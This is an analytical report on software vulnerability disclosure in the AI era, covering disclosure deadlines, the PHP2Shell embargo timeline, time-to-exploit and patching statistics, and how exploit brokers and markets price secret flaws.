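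These figures depend on how many attackers find the flaw on their own. If AI makes the flaw easier to find and the loss during secrecy rises from $1,000 to $4,000 a day, the best deadline in this example falls from 60 days to 40. A shorter deadline wouldn't help unless AI also made patches faster to write, because the vendor would start missing it.

Arora, Telang and Xu found that more time doesn't always produce a better patch. They also considered users who can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature. This lets the planner in their model set a shorter deadline, but it can raise the total cost because users who can't protect themselves suffer more. The planner knows all the costs, but in practice researchers apply the same round-number deadline to careful companies and overworked volunteers.

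### The rules now in force

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. If the flaw is still unfixed at the deadline, the team publishes the details. Otherwise, it waits until 30 days after the fix so that users have time to install it.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline about a week after each report. It still withholds all technical details. The team wanted to warn companies that build other people's code into their products and often ship a fix long after the original developer has written it. The trial gives evaluators the date of the report to the vendor, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could not find for any of the flaws they examined.

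China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. A vendor must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Researchers may not publish details of the flaw before the vendor has a fix unless the vendor agrees and they have told the authorities. They may never publish tools made for exploiting the flaw, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the vendor. The state therefore learns of flaws before the public does. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (2023) traces how reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

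These rules don't bind everyone who studies Chinese products. Researchers outside China can publish a flaw in a Chinese product through an independent issuer of CVE entries without the vendor's cooperation (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*).

OpenAI and Anthropic have written policies for flaws that their own models find in other people's software. Both policies include human review, according to Syed and Khan's *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 policy is to tell the vendor privately and set no default deadline, though the company reserves the right to publish when it thinks the public interest requires it. Anthropic's March 2026 policy sets a default deadline of 90 days, and the company generally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing technical details.

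| Rule | What the public learns at first | What is withheld | Who holds it | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Vendor, product, date of report, deadline | All technical details | Google and the vendor | Day 90 if there is no fix, otherwise 30 days after the fix |
| China, 2021 | Nothing | All details, and exploit tools even after a fix | The finder, the vendor and the state | The vendor's fix, or indefinitely for exploit tools |
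| OpenAI | Nothing | All details | OpenAI and the vendor | No default date |
| Anthropic | Usually nothing | All details | Anthropic and the software's maintainers | Day 90 if there is no fix, otherwise about 45 days after the fix |

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also published hashes of some of its unreleased reports. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. It reveals nothing about the contents, but once the document is released, anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic had it in April. An evaluator could use such hashes to establish which reports a company already had on the day of her test, but only after the reports are released.

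The amount of withheld material has grown quickly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large companies and other organisations for defensive work. Within a month, according to figures Mosk cites, they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, most of them still undisclosed. All the rules in the table depend on a small number of people keeping such flaws secret for weeks or months.

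### PHP2Shell, day by day

The best recent test of that assumption is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP. About 70 per cent of the websites whose server-side language is known use PHP. The flaws are in PHP's memory management and error handling, and under the right conditions they let a stranger run code on the server.

Most of the accounts come from parties with something to defend. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the account of the PHP Foundation, which funds much of the work on the language. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *642 posts tagged “security”*, reproduces part of that account, along with a timeline from Wiz, a Google-owned security company that reported one way of attacking PHP. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sets out and criticises the account given by Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the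 software supplier Chainguard. Evidence about attacks comes mostly from honeypots, decoy servers that security companies run to attract hackers. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports what Amazon's honeypots recorded, and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) logs activity on that company's honeypots.

| Date (2026 unless stated, times in UTC) | Who knew or did what | Record |
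|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds signs of the memory flaw, and the security team considers an exploit possible in theory | The PHP Foundation |
| 11 August | The security firm Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI reports the same underlying flaw | The PHP Foundation |
| 19–24 August | Wiz finds a flaw with the help of AI models, confirms attacks on Drupal and WordPress, and reports them | Willison |
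| 12 October | The PHP project reserves two CVE numbers | GreyNoise |
| 16 October | One of the researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the flaw that night | Barnes |
| 17 October | An unknown party tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon honeypot | Poireault |
| 20 October, 15:00 | The CVE numbers circulate on forums and social media without technical details | Willison |
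| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working | Willison |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon starts to see several different exploits | Poireault |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard ships fixed versions of PHP | Barnes |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fix | Willison |
| 28 October, 05:14 | An attacker breaks into a GreyNoise honeypot, the company's first confirmed success | GreyNoise |

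A developer noticed the memory problem in 2024 while fixing something else that an outside audit had found, and it stayed secret for two years before the embargo began. The security team drafted several repairs, but one would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier to crash servers, and others would have required changes to many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus, could not agree, and knew of no concrete way to exploit the flaw, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this "a structural failure". Arora, Telang and Xu would predict roughly this outcome when there is no deadline and the expected losses look small.

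The Foundation says that the fix became its security staff's top priority from 11 August. According to Wiz's timeline, PHP acknowledged Wiz's reports and started work on a coordinated fix only on 21 September. The two accounts are compatible if the later date refers only to Wiz's reports, but an outsider who had only one of them could be wrong by almost six weeks about when the work began.

### Whether the embargo held

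The secrecy held for about ten weeks, as far as anyone can tell, and then details came out in stages. The existence of the flaws became public 23 hours before the release. Five hours later, Calif's video showed that an attack worked and revealed a little about how. Chainguard released its fixed versions a little over six hours before everybody else, and a skilled reader can often work out a flaw from its fix. The project had originally planned the release for 22 October but moved it forward a day in response to the first leak, so each leak came a day earlier relative to the original plan.

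The person who posted the CVE numbers on the forum Hacker News says in Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* that they wanted to warn people who follow PHP's release cycle and hadn't known of any embargo. Other users were leaking too. Close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo by the end, according to Nils Adermann, a board member of the Foundation, so a leak was always likely.

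The Foundation could not simply release the fix as soon as the news was out. Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure* that distributors were still packaging it, and many users would have had no easy way to update. Yet the leak did help some users. French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could patch, knowing almost nothing about the flaws except that they existed and were serious. This supports both Culp's view that defenders can act without technical details and Schneier's view that they are better off knowing something.

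Lorenc gives three reasons for shipping early. First, Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with very little effort, using its own tools and a frontier AI model with a basic prompt. Second, much about the coming fix was already public. Third, he says other companies in the disclosure group had confirmed that attackers were using exploits, a case in which disclosure guidelines permit early release. Adermann replies that there were no confirmed exploits, only people probing and trying. The Foundation likewise says its security team had identified no functional exploit by the time of release.

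Much of this dispute is about the word "exploit". Amazon detected several exploits about twelve hours before the release, but its researchers couldn't tell whether they would have worked on real systems. Syed and Khan suggest labelling attempts and confirmed break-ins separately. With those labels, Barnes and Lorenc can both be mostly right, because there were attempts but nobody had confirmed a success. Barnes argues that somebody is always probing, so if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could last. That seems a good objection to Lorenc's third reason, but it doesn't address his first. If one company could find the flaw in a night after a vague hint, an attacker with a similar model might have found it too.

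The attempt on 17 October is the hardest in the record to interpret when measuring uplift. It came four days before disclosure, from an address at a commercial anonymising service, and Amazon doesn't know how the sender learned of the flaws. Someone inside the embargo may have leaked the flaws, or the sender may have found them independently, with or without AI. If it was a leak, only people with the right contact had the exploit, and the baseline for everyone else was still close to zero. But if the sender found the flaws independently, other skilled attackers probably could have too, so their baseline was already higher. An evaluator who tested a model on PHP on 18 October would have found nothing in public documents and had no way to tell which explanation was right.

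*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with this, since the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaws came 67 days after the PHP team received the first working attack. But honeypots only record attackers who happen to target them, and a careful attacker would avoid testing a valuable secret on random servers.

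### What stayed hidden after the fix

The release on 21 October ended the embargo but didn't give everyone a working attack. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Independent researchers published proofs of concept within hours, but CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) found no mass exploitation in the first five days, because no public exploit yet worked reliably against PHP's default setup. By 28 October, GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 exploitation attempts and confirmed two successes, both from one attacker.

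The same day, however, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and breaching a network connected with the US government. So for at least part of that week, a reliable exploit was probably still a withheld detail, known to a few attackers rather than a few defenders. Someone who saw a proof of concept online and recorded the attack as publicly available would have set most attackers' baseline too high. A model that turned the unreliable public code into a reliable attack would still have provided a lot of uplift, even though the flaw was well known by then.

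This will matter for years on some servers. The flaws go back to PHP 5.4, but the PHP project fixes only versions 8.2 and later. Servers running versions 5.4 through 8.1 will remain vulnerable until their operators upgrade to a fixed version.

Better records would settle some of these questions. Syed and Khan propose a system in which each party signs its messages and a shared log records who approved the release of which details, to whom and until when, but not the sensitive material itself. The system also treats reserving a CVE number, telling the vendor and publishing an advisory as separate events. In tests on constructed cases, it accepted all 25 valid ones and rejected all 650 invalid ones, which shows that the software applies its rules correctly. Nobody has tried it in a real disclosure, and a log of authorised messages would not have contained the hint to Chainguard or the source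 of the 17 October attack.

### Cryptographic weaknesses without a vendor

PHP had maintainers who could write a patch, and everyone had agreed on a publication date. In early December 2026 a dispute began over AI discoveries that may lack both. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and software updates. According to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, published by Digg, the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

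The companies responded on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, objects to slowing the research. She favours careful disclosure, but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Schneier had earlier made the same point about independent discovery, and PHP2Shell makes it hard to dismiss. The case for the NSA's request is that a serious weakness in a widely used cipher could do far more damage than a flaw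 in one program, and that even a short head start might help defenders a lot.

The usual 90-day deadline doesn't fit a flaw in a cryptographic method well. The deadline works by putting pressure on a vendor, and a cryptographic method may have no vendor. Thousands of products can use the same method, and replacing it can take years. Replacing it also doesn't protect messages that somebody recorded earlier and can decrypt later. There is no agreed longer period for cases where 90 days is too short, and no agreement on who should hold the details in the meantime. The NSA is an uncomfortable choice because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones.

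Outsiders therefore can't say what is being withheld, or check the companies' statement that it poses no immediate threat. The companies face a similar problem in deciding what their models should refuse. If a model refuses questions about one cipher but answers questions about all the others, its refusals could reveal where the weakness is.

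## Measuring how quickly flaws are exploited and patched

An evaluator can't see withheld details, but attacks and patches leave dated records that give some idea of what attackers already have. The most quoted figure is time to exploit, the interval between a stated starting point and the first known exploitation. Different writers have attributed values of minus seven days, 10 hours and 44 days to the same report, *M-Trends 2026*, by the Google-owned incident-response company Mandiant. An evaluator therefore has to find out what such a number measures before using it.

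### What a time-to-exploit figure counts

The starting point can change the measured interval a lot. Larkfield's first attack came 19 days after the patch but 26 days after the fix entered the public repository. Studies also differ in whether they end the interval when exploit code appears, at the first recorded attack, or when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA waits for reliable evidence of an attack, so an interval that ends with its listing is usually somewhat too long.

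A negative value means the attack came before the starting event. Suppose a careful intruder had read Larkfield's repository and broken into a server on day 44. The time to exploit would then be minus three days counted from the patch, but plus four counted from the repository fix. Published tables would still list 19 days unless somebody discovered the break-in.

Announcing Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* report, Kutscher (2026) gives an estimated mean time to exploit of minus seven days for 2025 and concludes that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". Time to exploit is measured from the patch's release to the first observed attack. A few very early attacks can make the mean negative even when most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers first exploited five flaws 90 days before the patch, 3 days before it, and 5, 10 and 43 days after it, the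 mean would be minus seven days, although three of the five attacks came after the patch. Kutscher may well be right, but the share of flaws exploited before a patch would be better evidence.

The other two numbers come from secondary reports. FoxxeLabs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* attributes to M-Trends a median of 10 hours between public disclosure and the first working exploit. Claw Times attributes to it an average of 44 days to develop an exploit. Neither figure is in Kutscher's announcement. Both measure the time until exploit code appears, not until an attack, so they wouldn't be comparable with minus seven days even if they were well measured. Mandiant's own average was 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, so Claw Times may have picked up an old figure.

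All these statistics also leave out attacks that nobody detected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) bases its metrics on the company's investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Exploits were the way in for 32 per cent of intrusions, more than any other method. But investigators can't always date the break-in. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed on networks for an average of 393 days, while standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days, so the evidence of how they got in has often gone by the time anyone looks. The data are most likely to miss quiet, patient intruders, who are probably also the most likely to use withheld details.

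Recent flaws have had less time to be attacked, which can make attackers seem to be speeding up when they aren't. A flaw published in 2018 and first attacked in 2024 counts as about 2,000 days, but one published in 2025 and first attacked in 2031 isn't in anyone's data yet. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports the steepest fall in time to exploitation in the literature. Across 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits from ten sources, the median was 771 days for 2018, 68 for 2021 and 5.3 for 2023, and by 2025 it had reached zero. If those are years of publication, no flaw from 2025 could yet have taken 771 days, however slow attackers were. Some of the fall is probably real, but the paper's exponential curve, which gives a median of one day by 2028, shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, builds AI security tools.

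*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effect on vulnerability research, mostly avoids this problem by giving every flaw the same amount of time to be listed. It counts only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record, and leaves out records less than 90 days old. The median time from record to listing stayed between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. But the 90-day window can't show whether attackers are exploiting older flaws sooner.

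| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Patch release | First observed attack | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |
| Mayoral-Vilches | Disclosure | Exploit in one of ten sources | Median of 771 days in 2018, 0 in 2025 |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | CISA listing, if within 90 days | Median of 2–5 days each year, 2022–2026 |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | First public exploit code | Median of 1–2 days in 2020–2025, 5 in 2026 |

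The last row shows public exploit code arriving slightly later in 2026, although most people expected it to arrive sooner. All four rows cover only flaws for which an exploit or attack eventually appeared, so they don't show how likely attackers are to exploit a particular flaw.

### What sets off attacks

Attackers who exploit a flaw might have already known about it, worked it out from the patch, or read published details. An evaluator needs to know which, because a model that reads patches adds little for attackers who learned about the flaw another way.

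The best evidence on attackers' knowledge of flaws before public disclosure is still *Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş. They had records from Symantec's security software of which files had appeared on 11 million Windows computers, and when. For malicious files known to exploit particular flaws, they looked up the first day each file had appeared on any of those computers. If that day came before the flaw's public disclosure, they had found a zero-day attack. They found 18 flaws exploited this way, including 11 not previously known to have been used in zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest for about two and a half years.

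Most of those attacks had reached very few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000. So some attackers knew about the flaws beforehand, often for a long time, but nearly everybody else started exploiting them after disclosure. The method could only find attacks that put a recognisable file on a computer running Symantec's software, so it would have missed most attacks on web servers like Larkfield's.

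The effect of a patch is harder to separate from the effect of publication, because the two usually arrive together. Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang tried to separate them in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), using attacks recorded by honeypots. On average, flaws that were both public and patched attracted more attacks than flaws that were secret, or public without a patch. After adjusting for the time since publication and patching, they found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks, though attacks slowly rose again later, while patching a secret flaw set off a spike of attacks that then faded.

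The spike is consistent with attackers learning from patches, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the patch for a secret flaw is also the first public notice that the flaw exists. A better test would compare fixes vendors announced with similar fixes they shipped silently. If attacks followed the silent fixes too, attackers must have been reading the patches.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared attacks on flaws that finders had published in full with attacks on flaws that had gone through limited disclosure. Full disclosure tended to bring the first attack sooner, spread attacks faster and took them to more of the target organisations. It did not change the total number of attacks, but they came earlier in the flaw's life. Early attacks do more harm because fewer systems have the patch.

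The effect of full disclosure was also larger in periods when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because security staff were overstretched. If that still holds, published details should be more dangerous in 2026, when reports of flaws have more than doubled, than when Mitra and Ransbotham collected their data. But finders choose which flaws to publish in full, and those flaws may differ from the others in ways the data don't record. Nobody has randomly assigned flaws to full or limited disclosure, and vendors seem unlikely to agree to it.

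Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents inside companies. At least two groups were exploiting one of the flaws before a patch existed, and another three joined in after Microsoft released patches in late July 2025. A time-to-exploit table would contain only the date of the earliest attack, so an evaluator who relied on it would conclude that all the groups had the exploit before the patch. For the three later groups, the baseline before July may have been close to zero.

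It is therefore well established that attacks rise after a flaw is published, and that a smaller number of attackers know about it beforehand. The separate effect of the patch is less certain. An effect is plausible, and AI models have built exploits from public patches within hours in tests, but researchers mostly can't use attack records to separate the effect of a patch from that of its announcement.

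### More exploited flaws in 2026

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the monthly averages. RCE, or remote code execution, is the ability to run one's own code on someone else's machine. The n-day row below is the difference between the other two rows.

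| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |

N-days account for about 60 per cent of the increase, and their number nearly tripled. The rise in zero-days is smaller but still more than a third, and August alone had 22. For comparison, SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) gives Google's yearly counts of exploited zero-days as 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Attackers' detected use of zero-days did not grow steadily before 2026, and it's too early to tell whether steady growth began in August.

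Google suspects that AI is behind the growth in n-days. Greig (2026), in the Record article *Google*, states that hackers are getting better at using AI to scan patches. The passage he quotes from Google's analysis is more careful. It begins "It is possible that" and suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare product versions, patches, announcements and proofs of concept than to discover new zero-days. Google's count of exploited flaws can't show which tools the attackers used.

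A simpler explanation is that attackers had more flaws to choose from. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. That is a 2.3-fold increase, while the monthly number of exploited flaws in Google's data rose only 1.7-fold. The chance that attackers would exploit any given flaw may therefore have stayed the same or fallen. Some of the extra flaws were in widely used software. Oracle, Microsoft, Chrome and the Linux kernel were among the six issuers of CVE records responsible for two thirds of the increase.

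Exploitation had also begun to rise before this year's surge. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed flaws rated 7 to 10 out of 10 for severity rose from 71 cases in 2024 to 146 in 2025. It also found that the median time from publication to CISA's listing fell. This is consistent with Lbath and colleagues' finding of no trend, since a measure can fall from one year to the next without showing a trend over five years.

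### What AI can be shown to have changed

AI has changed the supply of known flaws, although nobody knows exactly how much. Lbath and colleagues found 2,290 records in the first ten months of 2026 that named an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in all of 2025. These were under 3 per cent of the year's records, but most records don't name any tool, so the true share is higher. Two other changes also fit with AI finding more flaws. Where the age of the code was known, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in the second half of 2026 as in 2025. People who had never before been credited with finding a flaw received 70 per cent of the credits, up from 51 per cent.

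An attack on a flaw that AI discovered doesn't show that the attackers used AI. An AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software without human direction. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of public disclosure, and five more groups were within seven. AI helped the people who reported the flaw. The attackers may also have used AI to build their exploits, or they may have worked from the advisory without it, as skilled attackers have for years. Mascellino notes that Google called attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator and not an established trend.

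The long fall in Mandiant's mean time to exploit is also poor evidence about AI. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. It has since turned negative because of zero-days, which are exploited before a patch exists, so those attacks can't have come from a model reading the patch. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

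Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack, and no source that attributed a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. They suggest that defenders may have kept up with more flaws and worse ones, or that attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues record.

The second reading matters more for uplift, because the catalogues would miss several kinds of help from AI. CISA's catalogue has one entry for a flaw whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand. Lbath and colleagues cite a campaign, among other incidents, in which AI agents were breaking into hundreds of online retailers for about $25 a target. A campaign like that can do a lot of damage without changing the median time to exploit. The median also had little room to fall, since it was already between two and five days in 2022.

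By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks and also promoted Google's own AI defence product. To measure such a shift, researchers could compare attacks on flaws whose patches anyone can read with attacks on flaws whose fixes stay on the vendor's own servers, before and after the release of a capable open-weight model. If AI is helping attackers to read patches, attacks should speed up or multiply mainly in the first group. Researchers would need to follow both groups for the same length of time and count victims as well as flaws.

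### How long patches take

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Telang and two colleagues used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to measure how publishing a flaw affects how quickly vendors patch it. Once a flaw was public, vendors that hadn't yet released a patch were nearly two and a half times as likely to do so on any given day. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Publication therefore brings forward both attacks and patches, so a study that measures only one will give a one-sided estimate of its effect.

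AI hasn't noticeably shortened the time from report to fix overall. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days for a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the yearly median for fixed flaws stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. Vendors may be working to the deadline, as in the economic model of disclosure, or fixes may simply take that long. Chrome's developers were quicker, with medians in 2026 of 36 to 45 days for outside reports and 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder.

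Those medians cover only flaws that somebody fixed. When programmes sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed between 5 and 26 per cent of the reported flaws. Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly by early November, and maintainers had fixed 165 of the flaws. A growing number of people know the details of the rest, which have not yet been patched.

Organisations take months more to install patches. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws known to be exploited and 107 days for the others. The 20-day difference suggests that organisations give exploited flaws only slightly higher priority. Moody's, a credit-rating company, used data that the security-rating firm Bitsight had gathered by February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Moody's warns that both attackers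 and defenders may have sped up since then.

Other measurements differ because they count different things. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that organisations had fully remediated only 26 per cent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Full remediation is a demanding test. If a company has ten servers and each has a 90 per cent chance of being up to date, the chance that all ten are is 35 per cent. Lbath and colleagues also cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers in which silent automatic updates reached half the machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. An evaluator should use a figure for the kind of system the attacker is targeting, since a company's file-transfer server probably gets patched later than an employee's browser.

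### Turning the records into two curves

To calculate a baseline for a particular date, the evaluator needs two curves. E(t) is the probability that a working exploit is public by day t, and V(t) is the share of systems still unpatched on day t. Both curves must start on the same day, which for Larkfield is day 47, when the patch is released.

The exploit curve has to include flaws that never get an exploit. She can write it as

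E(t) = p × F(t),

where p is the share of flaws that ever get a public exploit and F(t) is the share of those exploits that have appeared by day t. Householder and colleagues found public exploit code for about 4 per cent of flaws within a year, so p is roughly 0.04 for an average flaw. The 2026 median of five days means that F(5) is about one half. An average flaw therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of having public exploit code after five days. Someone who used the median alone would have guessed 50 per cent.

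To estimate the curve from her own data, she has to allow for recent flaws. Suppose she follows 100 flaws. Ten get an exploit within 30 days, and another 30 have no exploit by day 30, when her data on them ends. Of the remaining 60, six get an exploit between day 30 and day 90. Dividing 16 exploits by 100 flaws gives 16 per cent, which is too low because it assumes that none of the 30 recent flaws will get an exploit by day 90. The Kaplan–Meier method, which statisticians developed for medical trials that patients leave early, instead multiplies the chances that a flaw gets through each period without an exploit. Here that is 90/100 × 54/60, or 81 per cent, so the estimate of E(90) is 19 per cent.

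A severe flaw in a popular internet-facing server is much more likely to get an exploit than a minor one in an obscure plug-in, so the evaluator should estimate p from similar flaws rather than from the average flaw. She also has to check that the exploit code works. Lbath and colleagues drew on Exploit-DB, Metasploit and GitHub repositories, and a repository can contain code that only crashes a test machine. The early PHP2Shell proofs of concept, for example, were unreliable.

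The simplest assumption for the patch curve is that the unpatched share halves every 87 days, so V(t) = 2^(−t/87). Real organisations are more varied. Suppose that the unpatched share halves every week for 40 per cent of systems and every 331 days for the other 60 per cent. The overall median is still 87 days, but the curve has a different shape.

The table shows both versions of each curve. The exploit curves use F(t) = t/(t + 5), a convenient formula with a median of five days, and an invented p of 0.6 for the Larkfield flaw.

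| Days after the patch | Exploit public, average flaw | Exploit public, Larkfield | Unpatched, steady halving | Unpatched, fast and slow groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2% | 35% | 95% | 79% |
| 30 | 3% | 51% | 79% | 58% |
| 90 | 4% | 57% | 49% | 50% |
| 365 | 4% | 59% | 5% | 28% |

Moody's median fits both patch curves equally well, although the curves differ by a factor of about five after a year. To choose between them, the evaluator needs at least one more data point, such as the share of systems still unpatched after six months or a year. She should also check whether systems that disappeared from the data were patched or just went offline.

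The exploit curve changes as news comes in. If nobody has published an exploit within two weeks of Larkfield's patch, the chance that anyone ever will drops from 60 to about 28 per cent, and the chance that someone will in the following week is about 8 per cent. If an exploit appears, the probability becomes 100 per cent and the curve is no longer needed.

The two curves also affect each other. Publishing an exploit prompts some administrators to patch, so multiplying E(t) by V(t) can overstate the share of systems exposed to public exploit code. However, the systems that remain unpatched may belong to organisations with generally weak defences, which would make them easier to attack than the average system.

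E(t) covers only public exploits, so it leaves out the two groups that had the SharePoint exploit before the patch and any government that bought an exploit. SiliconANGLE reported that Google attributed more of the zero-day exploitation in 2025 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell hacking tools to governments, than to traditional state espionage groups. For the vendors' customers, the probability of having a working exploit can be close to 1 before the curve starts.

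## Using exploit sales to price secret knowledge

An evaluator can't tell from patches and published code which secret exploits a broker's customers have, but exploit prices give some idea of what one costs someone who has money and knows a seller. Real sale prices rarely become public, and advertised prices are easy to misread.

### How a sale works

Suppose the researcher who found the flaw in Larkfield's file-transfer server had gone to a broker on day 3 instead of to the company. She can't send her exploit and ask for an offer, because a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay, but the broker won't pay for something it hasn't tested. So she first describes which versions the exploit works on, what access it gives and how often it fails. If the broker is interested, they agree terms, she hands over the exploit and the broker tests it.

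Exploit buyers and sellers both worry about being cheated. An analysis of leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments, found a high level of distrust between them, according to Loeb (2016). A broker whom both sides have dealt with before can reduce this problem for a fee. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) reports that two former brokers independently put the commission at about 15 to 17 per cent.

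The contract must also specify who else may have the exploit. *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits* (2020) points out that an exploit is information, so its owner can sell it to several buyers. Every extra user makes it more likely that a defender notices an attack and tells the vendor, after which the exploit is worth little. Buyers who want long-lasting secret access therefore pay more for exclusivity. Government buyers usually also want maintenance, because an ordinary software update can break an exploit even if nobody else has found the flaw.

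Brokers often pay in stages so that the seller shares the risk of a patch. Suppose the price is $60,000, with half due on acceptance, a quarter after three months and a quarter after six. The later payments stop if Larkfield patches the flaw. If the flaw has a 90 per cent chance of lasting three months and an 80 per cent chance of lasting six, the expected payment is $55,500. After a 15 per cent commission, the researcher can expect about $47,000, though both sides would describe the sale as a $60,000 deal.

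### Brokers, bounties and criminal forums

The researcher had other potential buyers. Many vendors run bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws privately. The vendor only needs enough information to write a fix, so it pays much less than someone buying a reliable, secret attack. RAND's 2017 study of zero-days put average payments on bounty platforms at $300 to $650 per flaw, although a few rewards reached hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some companies buy flaws, warn their own customers and report the flaws to the vendor. Netragard, a security company that used to broker exploits, put the average payment from these programmes at $500 to $5,000.

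*Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) describes how many states buy hacking capabilities on the open market, where brokers and other intermediaries connect them with developers. Its anonymous interviewees included brokers and senior staff of hacking companies. States differ in what they buy, and *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) argues that American procurement favours expensive zero-days. But even mature intelligence agencies still mostly use exploits for known flaws, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*.

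Criminal forums also sell many exploits for known flaws. BetaNews' *Uncovering the market in vulnerability exploits* (2023) lists asking prices that the security company Flashpoint found in the first half of that year. An exploit for an Adobe Commerce flaw that had been public since February 2022 cost $30,000. A Windows exploit cost $8,000 as a finished program and $13,000 with its source code, which a buyer could adapt.

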